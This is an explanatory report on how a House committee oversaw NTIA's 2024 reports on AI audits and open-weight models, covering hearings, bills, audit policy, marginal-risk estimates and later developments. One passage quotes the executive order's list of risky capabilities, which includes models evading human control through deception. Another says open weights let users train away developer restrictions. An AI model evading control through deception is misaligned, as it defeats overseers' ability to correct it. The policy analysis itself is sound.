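# House Energy and Commerce Oversight of NTIA's Reports on AI Accountability and Open-Weight Models

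## What NTIA does and how its AI work came before the House in 2023

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In 2024, under its administrator Alan Davidson, it published two reports on artificial intelligence. The first, in March, covered how to hold the developers and users of AI systems accountable, and the second, in July, covered powerful AI models that anyone can download. The House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees NTIA, mostly through its Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. Subcommittee members had already asked Davidson about NTIA's AI work in May 2023, at a hearing they had called to discuss broadband grants and radio spectrum.

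### The agency's role and the House's tools

Congress set out NTIA's duties in section 902 of title 47 of the US Code. The agency advises the President, manages the radio frequencies used by federal bodies such as the Defense Department, and presents the executive branch's position on spectrum to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial communications. It also runs a radio research laboratory, oversees FirstNet (a wireless network for emergency responders), represents the United States in the international body that coordinates internet domain names, and awards grants. The committee's majority staff described these functions in a memo for the May hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2023). None of them gives NTIA the power to regulate AI companies, so it cannot license models or inspect or fine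 developers. It can gather evidence, publish findings and make recommendations for others to act on.

By 2023, NTIA's grant programs involved far more money than the rest of its work. The largest, Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), had $42.45 billion to give states to build internet connections. NTIA had $62 million that year for its own running costs, and the staff memo listed its workforce as 154 full-time equivalents. The agency asked for about $110 million for 2024, including $42 million for broadband programs and $17 million for domestic and international policy, the budget heading closest to its AI work.

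The subcommittee cannot dictate NTIA's conclusions, but it can call the administrator to a hearing, where each member gets five minutes, send written questions afterwards, write letters, and draft bills that change the agency's mandate. The printed record of the May hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Oversight and Reauthorization of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2024), contains evidence of all four. Members had until June 7 to submit written questions. The documents they placed in the record include a 2022 letter to Davidson from Senator Roger Wicker and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the full committee in 2023. The agenda listed 18 pieces of legislation, most still drafts.

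One of those drafts, from the subcommittee's chairman, Bob Latta of Ohio, was a reauthorization bill, which renews and updates an agency's legal mandate and authorized spending. Reauthorization is the strongest of the four tools on paper, but Congress had last reauthorized NTIA in 1993 and had kept funding it through the separate appropriations process, so a stalled bill posed little threat to the agency.

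### The request for comment and the May hearing

NTIA began its AI accountability project in April 2023 with a request for comment, a notice asking the public for evidence and views before an agency writes a policy. The request focused mainly on AI audits, which are independent checks of whether an AI system does what its maker claims and meets a stated standard. Davidson (2023), in *Written Statement of Alan Davidson*, told the subcommittee that NTIA wanted to know which policies could support "audits, assessments, and other mechanisms to create earned trust in AI systems." NTIA would use the answers to recommend ways to verify that systems work as claimed and do not cause harm.

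A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A hiring tool that ranks applicants exactly as its seller advertises may still discriminate against some of them, and an auditor who checks only the seller's claims would pass it. When Davidson spoke to the members in person, he mostly described the first test.

On May 23, 28 members questioned him over three hours, and three of them asked about AI. Many of the rest asked about BEAD, including whether its rules favored fiber-optic cable over wireless and satellite links in places where fiber made no economic sense, whether the FCC's coverage maps were accurate enough to use in dividing the money, and whether local permitting would delay construction. Several pressed him on the FCC's authority to auction spectrum, which had lapsed in March. Communications Daily's *FCC Spectrum Authority, NTIA Mandate, BEAD Concerns Draw Focus in House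 Hearing* (2023) named spectrum legislation, broadband spending and reauthorization as the three priorities that drew equal attention. The majority staff's memo preparing members for the hearing had a similar focus. It ended with four key questions, on NTIA's budget, waste in broadband grants, spectrum coordination and public safety, and mentioned AI only in its description of the fourteenth bill on the list.

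Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, turned to AI after two questions about who would get BEAD money and jobs. She had written an Algorithmic Accountability Act to address built-in bias in automated decisions, and she told Davidson that AI needed more guardrails. She asked how NTIA and the rest of Commerce were working across the administration to keep the government's approach to AI "harmonized." Davidson answered that NTIA was part of a comprehensive approach across the administration and that its own "very specific role" was the request for comment. He wanted an audit to establish that an AI system "actually does what it says it is going to do," and wanted to know what government could do to reinforce that. He said little about coordination, naming no other agency and no process for settling differences between agencies. Clarke yielded back without a follow-up question.

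Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who co-chaired the bipartisan AI Caucus, spent most of her five minutes on the spectrum lapse. On AI, she asked only when Congress would see the comments NTIA had requested. Davidson replied that the comments were due on June 12, the only date given in answer to any of the three questions, and that NTIA would share them with Congress and the public after a quick filter for obscenities.

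The longest exchange came near the end, when Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, asked what challenges Davidson foresaw at the intersection of AI and communications networks. He compared NTIA's idea to financial audits, in which an auditor goes through a company's books after the fact to confirm that it made the money it said it made and paid the taxes it said it would pay. He said NTIA wanted to support "the same kinds of systems" for AI. The comparison shows that he had in mind an outside check of statements a company had already made. But financial auditors work from settled accounting rules, and Davidson did not explain what AI auditors would use instead.

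Cammack then asked for the number one risk of bringing AI into telecommunications systems. Davidson's short-term concerns were bias, which he said was already visible against particular communities, and privacy, meaning what data companies collect and how they use it. His long-term concerns were safety, security and job displacement. All of these apply to AI in general. Cammack had asked twice about communications networks, where NTIA has its own engineers and statutory duties, but Davidson said little about them beyond predicting that operators would deploy AI widely and saying that they should do so in a trustworthy way.

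Her last question returned to Clarke's subject, and this time Davidson was a little more specific. He said others at Commerce were heavily involved, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which works on AI risk. He added that agencies "from defense to employment" would examine AI in their own fields while NTIA took an overarching look at trustworthiness.

### A bill to order a study already under way

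The AI item on the May agenda was the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, H.R. 3369, which Josh Harder, a California Democrat, had introduced a week earlier with Robin Kelly of Illinois. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023) lists a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, as a third sponsor. The bill would have directed NTIA to study accountability measures for AI systems and hold public meetings. Clarke mentioned it approvingly at the hearing, but nobody asked Davidson how it differed from what he was already doing.

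The study proposed in the bill overlapped heavily with the work Davidson described. The Congressional Research Service's summary of a later version of the bill, reproduced in CongressDocket's *AI Accountability Act* (2025), defines accountability measures as mechanisms designed to give assurance about a system. This is similar to the "audits, assessments, and other mechanisms" in Davidson's testimony. Both efforts would also have relied on public input and ended in a report by NTIA.

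According to the majority staff's memo, however, Harder's draft called for a study of AI systems used by communications networks. That scope fits the subcommittee's jurisdiction but is narrower than NTIA's inquiry, which asked about AI systems in general. The public meetings were meant to find out what information people who interact with an AI system should have and how best to give it to them, while NTIA's inquiry, as Davidson described it, was about verification. Disclosure leaves consumers to judge the system themselves, whereas an audit gives that job to a specialist.

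H.R. 3369 would also have made the study a legal duty with a deadline. NTIA had started its inquiry on its own initiative and could narrow, delay or drop it. Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Marks Up AI Accountability Bill* (2023), a law firm's summary, gives the deadline as 18 months after enactment, with the report on the feedback going to the House committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. The requirement would have given the subcommittee real additional leverage, since its other tools are mostly questions and letters. But even if the bill had become law on the day the full committee approved it, the report would not have been due until January 2025, ten months after NTIA published its own.

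According to ProPublica's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023), a log of the bill's progress, the subcommittee forwarded an amended version by voice vote on July 12, 2023, and the full committee approved it 50–0 on July 27. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that members agreed about AI, because the bill called for a study. Members could vote for it as a first step toward binding rules or because it contained none.

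The committee filed its report on October 25, which put the bill on the Union Calendar, the list of measures waiting for House floor time. CongressDocket's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2023) shows no later action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. By then, NTIA's own report had removed much of the reason for the bill. Harder and Kelly nevertheless reintroduced it on February 27, 2025, as the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2025). That version, H.R. 1694, went to the same committee and had not advanced by June 2026.

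### The executive order and the December hearings

On October 30, 2023, five days after the committee reported Harder's bill, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave NTIA a second and quite different subject, model weights. These are the learned numbers that determine what an AI model outputs. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it, including by training away its developer's restrictions. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, after which the developer has no practical way to recall them.

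The order directed NTIA to study the benefits and risks of widely available weights for what it called dual-use foundation models, large general-purpose models that could perform tasks posing serious risks to security or public safety. Commerce had until late July 2024, 270 days after the order, to consult the public and report to the President. In remarks on open AI models on December 13, Davidson said NTIA's part of the department's AI work was "AI openness." He also listed a new AI Safety Institute at NIST and an inquiry into watermarking at the Patent and Trademark Office.

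He also put air quotes around "open source," explaining that what people call open-source AI is very different from open-source software. A programmer can read software's source code and see what it does, but nobody can read a model's weights that way because they are billions of numbers. A developer may also release the weights while keeping the training data and training code private.

Davidson had used the looser phrase, without the caution, the week before. In his written testimony for the subcommittee's December 5 hearing, *Written Statement of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson*, Davidson (2023) called "open-source AI systems" an area of immediate focus. He said they "pose unique risks" but could also support research and put AI tools within reach of startups, scientists and the public. He did not describe the risks or indicate which way NTIA was leaning, which is unsurprising because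 the study had barely begun. He was more definite about the older project on AI accountability, saying NTIA expected to publish its findings by the end of March 2024. NTIA did publish them that month.

AI took up three paragraphs of that statement, after much longer passages on broadband and spectrum. *Chairs Rodgers and Latta Announce NTIA Oversight Hearing* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2023) had given the hearing's subject as NTIA's role in advancing American communications leadership. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Doris Matsui (2023) of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, listed AI with BEAD, spectrum and cybersecurity as a field where NTIA could contribute, and stressed the agency's legal role as the President's adviser. A law firm's short account of the hearing, tlp.law's *December 7, 2023 Weekly Wireless Wrap-Up* (2023), mentions broadband programs,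 spectrum, FirstNet and wireless innovation, but not AI. The committee's follow-up also concerned broadband. On December 15 the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2023) wrote to Davidson about "troubling answers" he had given at the hearing, which suggested to the letter's signers that NTIA would permit the regulation of broadband rates.

Meanwhile, Republicans were increasingly criticizing the administration's AI policy, focusing on the executive order. FedScoop reported that at a subcommittee hearing on AI on November 14, Rodgers complained of "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" in the order and asked for a light-touch, market-driven approach. She repeated her criticism on December 13, when the full committee heard officials from the Commerce, Energy and Health departments. European Union negotiators had agreed on their AI Act the week before, and Rodgers feared that parts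 of the order had started down the same path. The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* quoted her as saying that Europe had "over-regulated technological innovation out of existence." She warned that overbearing rules would hold back American AI and limit the country's competitiveness.

In *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials* (2023), Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that any regulation of AI had to rest on a privacy law that limits how much data companies collect and makes them answerable for their algorithms. Rodgers had agreed in November that a national privacy and data security law should come first, and Davidson had told the subcommittee in May that the administration wanted one as well. Pallone and Rodgers disagreed about what else government should require of AI developers.

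Rodgers's warning applied only in part to NTIA. The order imposed reporting duties on companies developing the most powerful models, but it assigned NTIA only a consultation and a report, which put no burden on anyone who chose not to respond. From her point of view, the danger lay in what NTIA might recommend. Davidson was not among the witnesses that day. He was at an event held by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, giving his remarks on open models and opening the public consultation on the second report. According to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023), he promised pragmatic policies rooted in the technical, economic and legal realities of the technology.

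## The March 2024 report on AI accountability and the hearings that followed

On March 27, 2024, NTIA published the findings of the accountability inquiry it had opened the previous April. The *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, whose principal author was Ellen P. Goodman (2024), draws on more than 1,440 comments and on meetings with interested groups. About 1,250 of the comments came from individuals and about 175 from organizations. Industry sent about 48 percent of the organizations' comments, advocacy groups 37 percent and research bodies 15 percent.

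Nearly half of the individual commenters objected to AI companies training models on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Goodman left that subject almost entirely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which had their own inquiries. She concentrated on how outsiders can check an AI system and what should happen to the companies responsible if it fails the check.

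### The accountability chain

Goodman describes accountability as a chain that begins with a developer's documentation, its disclosures to users and the public, and the access it gives outside researchers. This information makes independent evaluation possible, through audits or red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Regulators can then use the evaluations to enforce rules, courts to award damages, and customers to decide whether to buy from someone else.

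The parts depend on each other. Suppose, for example, that a company sells a hospital group software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. The company claims that the software predicts who will stay for at least two years and treats men and women equally. It documents that it trained the software on one hospital's past hiring records and lets an outside auditor run test applications. The auditor finds that the predictions are accurate but that the software marks down anyone with a gap in employment, including many women who took time off to raise children. A rejected applicant could use that finding in a discrimination claim, a regulator could open an investigation, and other hospitals could refuse to buy the software.

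Without access to the software, the auditor would have only the company's own figures, which might not compare men with women. If the company published its documentation but nobody evaluated the software, a rejected nurse would have no reason to suspect it. And if no regulator, court or customer acted on the audit, the company could ignore it and keep selling the software. Goodman notes that people harmed by an AI system often cannot bring a claim because they cannot prove, or even recognize, that the system was responsible.

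The report also calls for broader audits than Davidson described in May 2023, when he compared an audit to a check of a company's books. Goodman accepts that some audits will only verify a seller's claims, but she recommends that auditors also apply their own criteria, regardless of those claims.

### The eight recommendations

NTIA had no power to carry out most of its own advice, so it addressed its eight recommendations to the federal government as a whole. It grouped them under guidance, support and regulatory requirements.

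The three recommendations on guidance needed little from Congress. NTIA asked federal agencies to work with outside groups on guidelines for what an AI audit should cover, how auditors should conduct it and who should qualify as an auditor. NIST already had part of this job under the 2023 executive order. NTIA also wanted standard disclosures, including labels like those on food, so that buyers could compare systems. NIST would lead that work too, and Goodman writes that legislation could speed it up but is not necessary. On liability, NTIA proposed that the government bring together legal experts, affected communities and others to advise on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The government can do this without a new statute. Courts and legislatures would decide whether to change who pays for the harm, and Goodman expected Congress and the states to take part.

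The two recommendations on support depended more on money. NTIA wanted agencies to provide test data, computing power and staff who could evaluate AI systems. It asked Congress to fund the AI Safety Institute at NIST and to establish a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers that then existed only as a pilot. It also asked agencies to pay for research into evaluation methods, durable watermarks for AI-generated material, and ways for outsiders to examine a model without exposing private data. Agencies could begin the research with their existing budgets, but a large program would need new appropriations.

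Of the three regulatory recommendations, the one on audits would affect companies most. NTIA advised agencies to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI systems "as needed," sometimes before release as well as after. Some agencies already had the authority. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, regulates some AI systems as medical devices, and most devices in its highest risk class need its approval before they go on sale. Others would need new powers from Congress. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces discrimination law against employers, cannot approve or reject hiring software before a company sells it.

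NTIA also wanted the government to build its capacity to handle AI risks that cut across industries. This could include national registries of high-risk AI systems and of audits, a database of incidents, and review of some systems before release. Goodman leaves open whether an existing agency or a new one would do this work. An existing agency could probably run a voluntary registry, but any agency would need a statute to block a release. Finally, NTIA recommended that the government require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to manage AI risks properly. The executive branch could do much of this through its purchasing rules, and the White House budget office had already drafted guidance on agencies' use of AI.

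### Where the report went beyond voluntary commitments

In 2023 the administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and transparency from leading AI developers. Goodman argues that future policy should "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that the government should require some measures, depending on the risk.

In a fact sheet released with the report, NTIA (2024) stated that agencies "should require independent audits and regulatory inspections" of high-risk systems, without the words "as needed." The full report is more cautious. Goodman acknowledges that requiring audits of every high-risk system may not yet be feasible, because AI auditing is still immature, and that some requirements may have to wait. The law firm Wiley, in *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, told companies that the report had no immediate or direct effect on them but gave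 agencies a roadmap for future rules.

A lack of standards would soon hinder anyone following that roadmap. Goodman accepts that AI auditors have no equivalent of financial auditors' accounting rules. International standards usually take about three years to write, and the technical bodies that write them are reluctant to make value judgments. A standard might cover how to measure the difference between men's and women's scores in the nursing software, but not how large a difference is acceptable. Goodman concludes that law or regulation must set such limits, but she does not propose any.

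Auditors' independence is also unresolved. An auditor paid by the company under review has a reason to be lenient. Some commenters wanted to borrow the independence rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate accounting. Others replied that auditors can satisfy formal rules and still serve whoever pays them. Strict rules could also leave too few auditors, since many people with the right expertise have ties to the industry. Goodman recognizes this dilemma and suggests certification programs could help. Until common standards exist, she wants auditors to disclose their methods and criteria for independence so that others can evaluate the audit.

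Legal liability is the issue the report leaves most unsettled. In the nursing example, the software company might argue that the hospital chose how to use the rankings, while the hospital might answer that it could not see how the software produced them. Commenters divided along similar lines. Salesforce, which sells AI tools that customers adapt, argued that the customer knows the risks of a particular use better than the developer does. Anthropic warned that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Senator Dick Durbin opposed any exemption for those who develop, deploy or use AI. Goodman also asks whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits, but treats the design of liability rules as largely outside the report's scope. Liability is one of the main consequences in her chain, so leaving it open makes it hard to judge how much an unfavorable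 audit would cost a developer.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

Hodan Omaar, a senior policy analyst at the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected to the report's focus on regulation. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that policy should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers rather than spend the money on auditors and lawyers. She preferred voluntary frameworks, calling them "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective" in a field that changes quickly.

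During NTIA's inquiry, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, had estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars." Goodman cites this estimate, along with another commenter's reply that audits are cheap compared with developing an AI system. Both may be right, since the developer of a large model could easily afford an audit that a small startup might not be able to.

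Goodman's case for mandatory evaluation rests mainly on incentives. Companies may judge their own systems too kindly and often keep the results private, and several commenters thought few would pay for an outside audit unless the law or their customers demanded one. She thinks the government could limit the cost by letting auditors ask specific questions instead of collecting all the underlying data, and by building on the assessments companies already make. She also expects audit requirements to help the profession mature, so the shortage of auditors is a reason to phase the requirements in rather than abandon them.

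Omaar's objection is strongest on timing. A rule written before auditors agree on their methods could force everyone to use a poor test, and Goodman partly concedes this by allowing for delay. But companies can ignore a voluntary framework, however adaptable it is, and Omaar's short statement does not address that problem. Goodman's evidence is also limited because she relies heavily on comments and on comparisons with other industries. One of her more concrete examples is NIST's testing of commercial facial recognition software since 2002, which found differences in accuracy by race and gender. This is good evidence that outside testing can find faults, but it doesn't establish that audits must be mandatory.

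On May 14, the day before Davidson was due to testify, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Latta and Matsui about NTIA. Most of the letter concerned broadband prices, spectrum, and the Chamber's view that NTIA was encouraging the FCC to overregulate. The section on AI covered only NTIA's forthcoming study of open-weight models. The Chamber praised the benefits of open models and complained that NTIA had given the public too little time to comment, but it did not mention the accountability report or mandatory audits.

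### The May 15 budget hearing

In 2023, Rodgers warned that overbearing rules would hold back American AI. In its March 2024 report, NTIA recommended mandatory audits for some AI systems. Seven weeks later, Davidson appeared before the subcommittee to discuss the agency's 2025 budget.

Davidson's written testimony contained about 160 words on AI and more than 500 on broadband grants. He told members that the accountability report called for more transparency, independent evaluations to verify claims about AI systems, and consequences for unacceptable risks or unfounded claims. He left out its recommendation that agencies require some of those evaluations, the part Republicans were most likely to oppose. He expected to deliver the open-weight report to the White House in July.

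The committee's leaders gave AI even less time. Latta (2024) spent most of *Subcommittee Chair Latta Opening Remarks at Hearing on NTIA's Budget* on BEAD and mentioned AI once, in a list of NTIA's other work. Rodgers (2024) discussed broadband prices, construction permits and spectrum in *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Hearing on NTIA's Budget*, but not AI. Among the Democrats, Pallone (2024) gave AI part of one sentence in *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr*. Matsui mentioned it twice and was the only one to say she hoped to discuss AI governance that day. She also described NTIA as "overseeing the deployment of AI systems," a power it does not have.

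The questioning was mostly about BEAD. Communications Daily's *House Hearing Blasts NTIA's Davidson on BEAD 'Rate Regulation'* (2024) describes repeated Republican complaints about the low-cost plan that internet providers must offer in return for BEAD money. The law that created BEAD requires such a plan but forbids NTIA to regulate broadband rates. Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, thought NTIA was in effect encouraging a cap of $30 a month, which Davidson denied. Other Republicans asked about the preference for fiber, labor rules, and when Iowans would get service. Democrats were more concerned that the Affordable Connectivity Program, which helped more than 23 million households pay for internet service, was running out of money.

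Communications Daily reported no question about AI, though its story may have left out a brief exchange, including any that Matsui began. AI was clearly a minor subject, for good reasons. NTIA was deciding that spring whether to approve each state's plan for its BEAD money, and members could still hope to influence decisions that affected their own districts, whereas the AI report placed no obligations on anyone.

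### Letters, late answers and the June 26 hearing

The committee's letters to Davidson also concentrated on broadband. In the letter of December 15, 2023, the committee's Republicans asked whether NTIA would approve state plans that set, froze or capped a price, which they counted as rate regulation. They gave Davidson until January 12 to reply. The letter does not mention AI, although its 16 signers include Cammack, who had questioned him about AI at the greatest length in May 2023, and Obernolte, a sponsor of the AI accountability bill.

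Members had also sent Davidson written questions after the December hearing and asked for answers within 30 days. On May 15, Latta called it "unacceptable" that the answers had not come until April 19. Rodgers made the same criticism during the hearing. Davidson pointed out that the questions were lengthy but conceded, "We should do better." Written questions are one of the few ways members can get detailed answers on subjects they don't reach in five minutes of questioning, so such delays are a particular problem for minor hearing topics such as AI.

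On June 26, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes NTIA, testified before a different Energy and Commerce subcommittee, the one on innovation, data and commerce. AI was on the agenda this time. Hill Heat's *The Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Commerce Budget* (2024) described the hearing's focus as technology and manufacturing, "including AI and the blockchain," along with travel and tourism. Jan Schakowsky of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, listed trustworthy AI among the department's important work. Pallone began with the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing. WTTL's *Raimondo Defends Commerce Budget on the Hill*, a trade publication's account, led with Raimondo's warning that Republican budget cuts would weaken efforts to keep American technology from China. It is unclear whether anyone asked her about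 NTIA's accountability report.

Two weeks later, the committee's leaders again pressed Davidson about BEAD. Communications Daily (2024) reported on July 10 that Rodgers, Latta and oversight subcommittee chair Griffith had written to him about NTIA's review of state plans. They suspected that NTIA was judging the plans by standards that violated Congress's intent and the law that created the program. That week the House Appropriations Committee also voted 31–26 for a bill that would give NTIA $56.5 million for 2025, 4 percent less than it received for 2024 and over 15 percent less than the administration requested.

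## The July 2024 report on open-weight models and how its advice has held up

NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, 2024, about three weeks after the committee's leaders wrote to Davidson about BEAD. The executive order had asked for a study of the benefits and risks of open-weight models and for policy recommendations. NTIA collected 332 public comments and held two public events before issuing the report. It recommended leaving the publication of model weights unrestricted for the time being, while building the means to detect and respond to a serious danger.

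### The models in question

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning it learns by predicting parts of the data rather than from labels written by people. The model must have at least tens of billions of weights, or parameters, and work in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

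NTIA read the size requirement as a cutoff of 10 billion parameters and listed it among the report's limitations. Meta's Llama 3 8B is too small to meet the definition, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. People also use image models well below the cutoff to make sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. NTIA therefore advised the government to also consider other features, such as a model's training data and its results on specific tasks.

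### Marginal risk

Closed models and search engines can also help people do harm, so NTIA asked about marginal risk, meaning how much harm publishing the weights would add. In remarks that CDO Magazine reported in early 2024, Davidson said NTIA had already learned the importance of focusing on this risk.

To estimate it, an analyst names a harm and predicts how much of it would occur if a developer published a model's weights. The analyst then predicts how much would occur anyway, with only closed models and existing tools, and subtracts the second figure from the first:

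marginal risk = expected harm with the weights published − expected harm without them

NTIA mentions voice-cloning fraud as a possible use of open models. For example, a criminal copies a young man's voice from an online video, phones his grandmother and asks for bail money. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, such calls would cost families $100 million a year if a developer published the weights of a new voice model. If the developer kept the weights private, the calls would still cost families $85 million a year, because criminals would use commercial voice services and older software instead. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is the difference, $15 million a year.

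The estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, meaning what criminals would do without the new model, which is hard to observe. Two analysts might agree that families would lose $100 million after the model is published. If one assumes that criminals could otherwise use only closed services with strict identity checks, she might put the losses without the model at $40 million, which makes the marginal risk $60 million. The other might point out that criminals already have copies of earlier open voice models and put those losses at $97 million, which leaves a marginal risk of $3 million.

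NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded both the risk from closed models and the risk from other technology, including AI models below the size cutoff. For any policy that would restrict publication, the risk also had to exceed the risk from weights already in circulation. That last condition makes sense because a restriction cannot remove the copies people already have.

But it can also miss a growing danger, because each new model may add only a little risk to the one before while the total keeps rising. NTIA partly recognized this, cautioning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) later argued that the US should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do, as well as by how far behind they are. An absolute measure like this would detect a danger that had built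 up in small steps.

### Why NTIA advised against restrictions

Most of the benefits NTIA described come from letting people use and study a model without its developer's permission. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Startups can adapt an open model instead of paying to train their own, and academics can study how it works. Outside auditors can test open models more thoroughly, which would help with the independent evaluations NTIA had recommended in March. NTIA also expected American open models to strengthen ties with allies and give the United States more influence over how other countries use AI.

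The evidence was stronger for some risks than for others. Sexual abuse imagery made with open models was already a problem. NTIA found that no model available at the time, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than information on the internet. It was unsure how much open models would add to cyberattacks, but thought their use in phishing and other deception might be the most significant near-term cyber risk. It also worried that countries such as China could build on American model weights for military purposes and so get around U.S. export controls on advanced chips.

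NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of model weights, monitoring the risks, and accepting or actively promoting openness. Supporters of restricting publication argued that it would keep dangerous capabilities from criminals and hostile states. Opponents replied that it would slow research, including safety research, and push investment and talent abroad. Some commenters believed the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA added that U.S. restrictions would not remove the risks unless other countries with capable developers imposed similar ones.

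NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence was not enough to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have removed some of the evidence needed to settle the question, since researchers learn about open models by using them. Monitoring would require government staff and impose reporting burdens on companies, which NTIA thought could fall hardest on small ones.

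### Collect, evaluate and act

NTIA's plan began with collecting evidence. NTIA wanted the government to standardize tests and audits of advanced models and to require some of them where it had the authority. The tests and audits would also cover closed models, because open models usually acquire the same abilities later. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track and set thresholds in advance.

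Evaluating the evidence means comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway," the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. The government would need engineers, social scientists and lawyers for this work. NTIA acknowledged that it did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

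If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider acting, and NTIA left it many options. The government could prohibit all public access to a model, allow access only through the developer's own servers, require a license before release, or order websites that host models to keep certain weights off their platforms. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and instead control dangerous materials, improve phishing filters, or better secure vulnerable computer systems. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any restriction on access. It did not examine in detail which restrictions would need a new law.

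An appendix illustrates the process with the example of AI helping someone make a weapon. The two indicators are how much expertise the person still needs, from a specialized doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If making the weapon requires a doctorate and materials from a heavily regulated supplier, the appendix suggests doing nothing. If it requires a master's degree and materials that a specialty supplier can sell without legal restrictions, the appendix suggests that the government consider restricting either certain models or the materials. NTIA offered this as an example and left the real thresholds to specialists.

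### The risk of finding out too late

The strongest argument against waiting is that nobody can recall published weights. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a system in which users share copies directly and no central owner can delete them. If monitoring shows that such a model is dangerous, the people most likely to misuse it may already have it. NTIA conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after a model is released.

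NTIA proposed watching the closed models. If testers found that the best closed model could, say, plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, the government would have until an open model caught up to decide what to do. In 2024 it was uncertain how long catching up would take. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the web version of the report's main chapter, cites one commenter's estimate of about a year and a half and another's of six months to a year. Meta and the open-model developer EleutherAI said the delay was hard or impossible to predict.

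This is a good reply only if the government can use the time. Someone has to test the closed model, recognize the danger and decide on a response before an open model catches up. The government also needs some power over whoever is about to publish that open model. NTIA's threshold system was meant to speed up the decision, but the report did not solve the problem of foreign developers.

### The AI Action Plan and the House

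The Trump administration supported open models despite its worries about China. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, praised their value to startups, academic researchers, and businesses with data too sensitive to send to a closed model's provider. It called for leading American open models "founded on American values." Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described this support as unexpected because some officials believed China was benefiting from knowledge the United States had shared.

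The AI Action Plan left the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer," FedScoop reported. NTIA had taken nearly the same position in practice a year earlier, but had left open the possibility that the government would override the developer. The plan also gave NTIA a much smaller job than the monitoring the agency had proposed. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, NTIA would convene meetings to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. It is unclear whether those meetings took place. A public session NTIA scheduled for March 2026 was about AI in wireless networks.

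It is also unclear whether the Energy and Commerce Committee ever held a hearing or sent a letter about the open-weight report. Two other House committees took up the subject in April 2026. The Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, according to Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

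In their November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the select committee found that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. They also found that no American open-weight model could compete on price and performance. The committees were worried about the use of Chinese weights in the United States. In 2024, NTIA had worried mainly about China using American weights, and had observed that many American open models were better than most closed models made elsewhere.

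### CAISI's tests and the shrinking gap

The government carried out part of NTIA's advice on testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to NIST's AI Safety Institute. CAISI's early findings on Chinese models were reassuring for American developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI also found Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, weaker at cyber tasks than even older American models.

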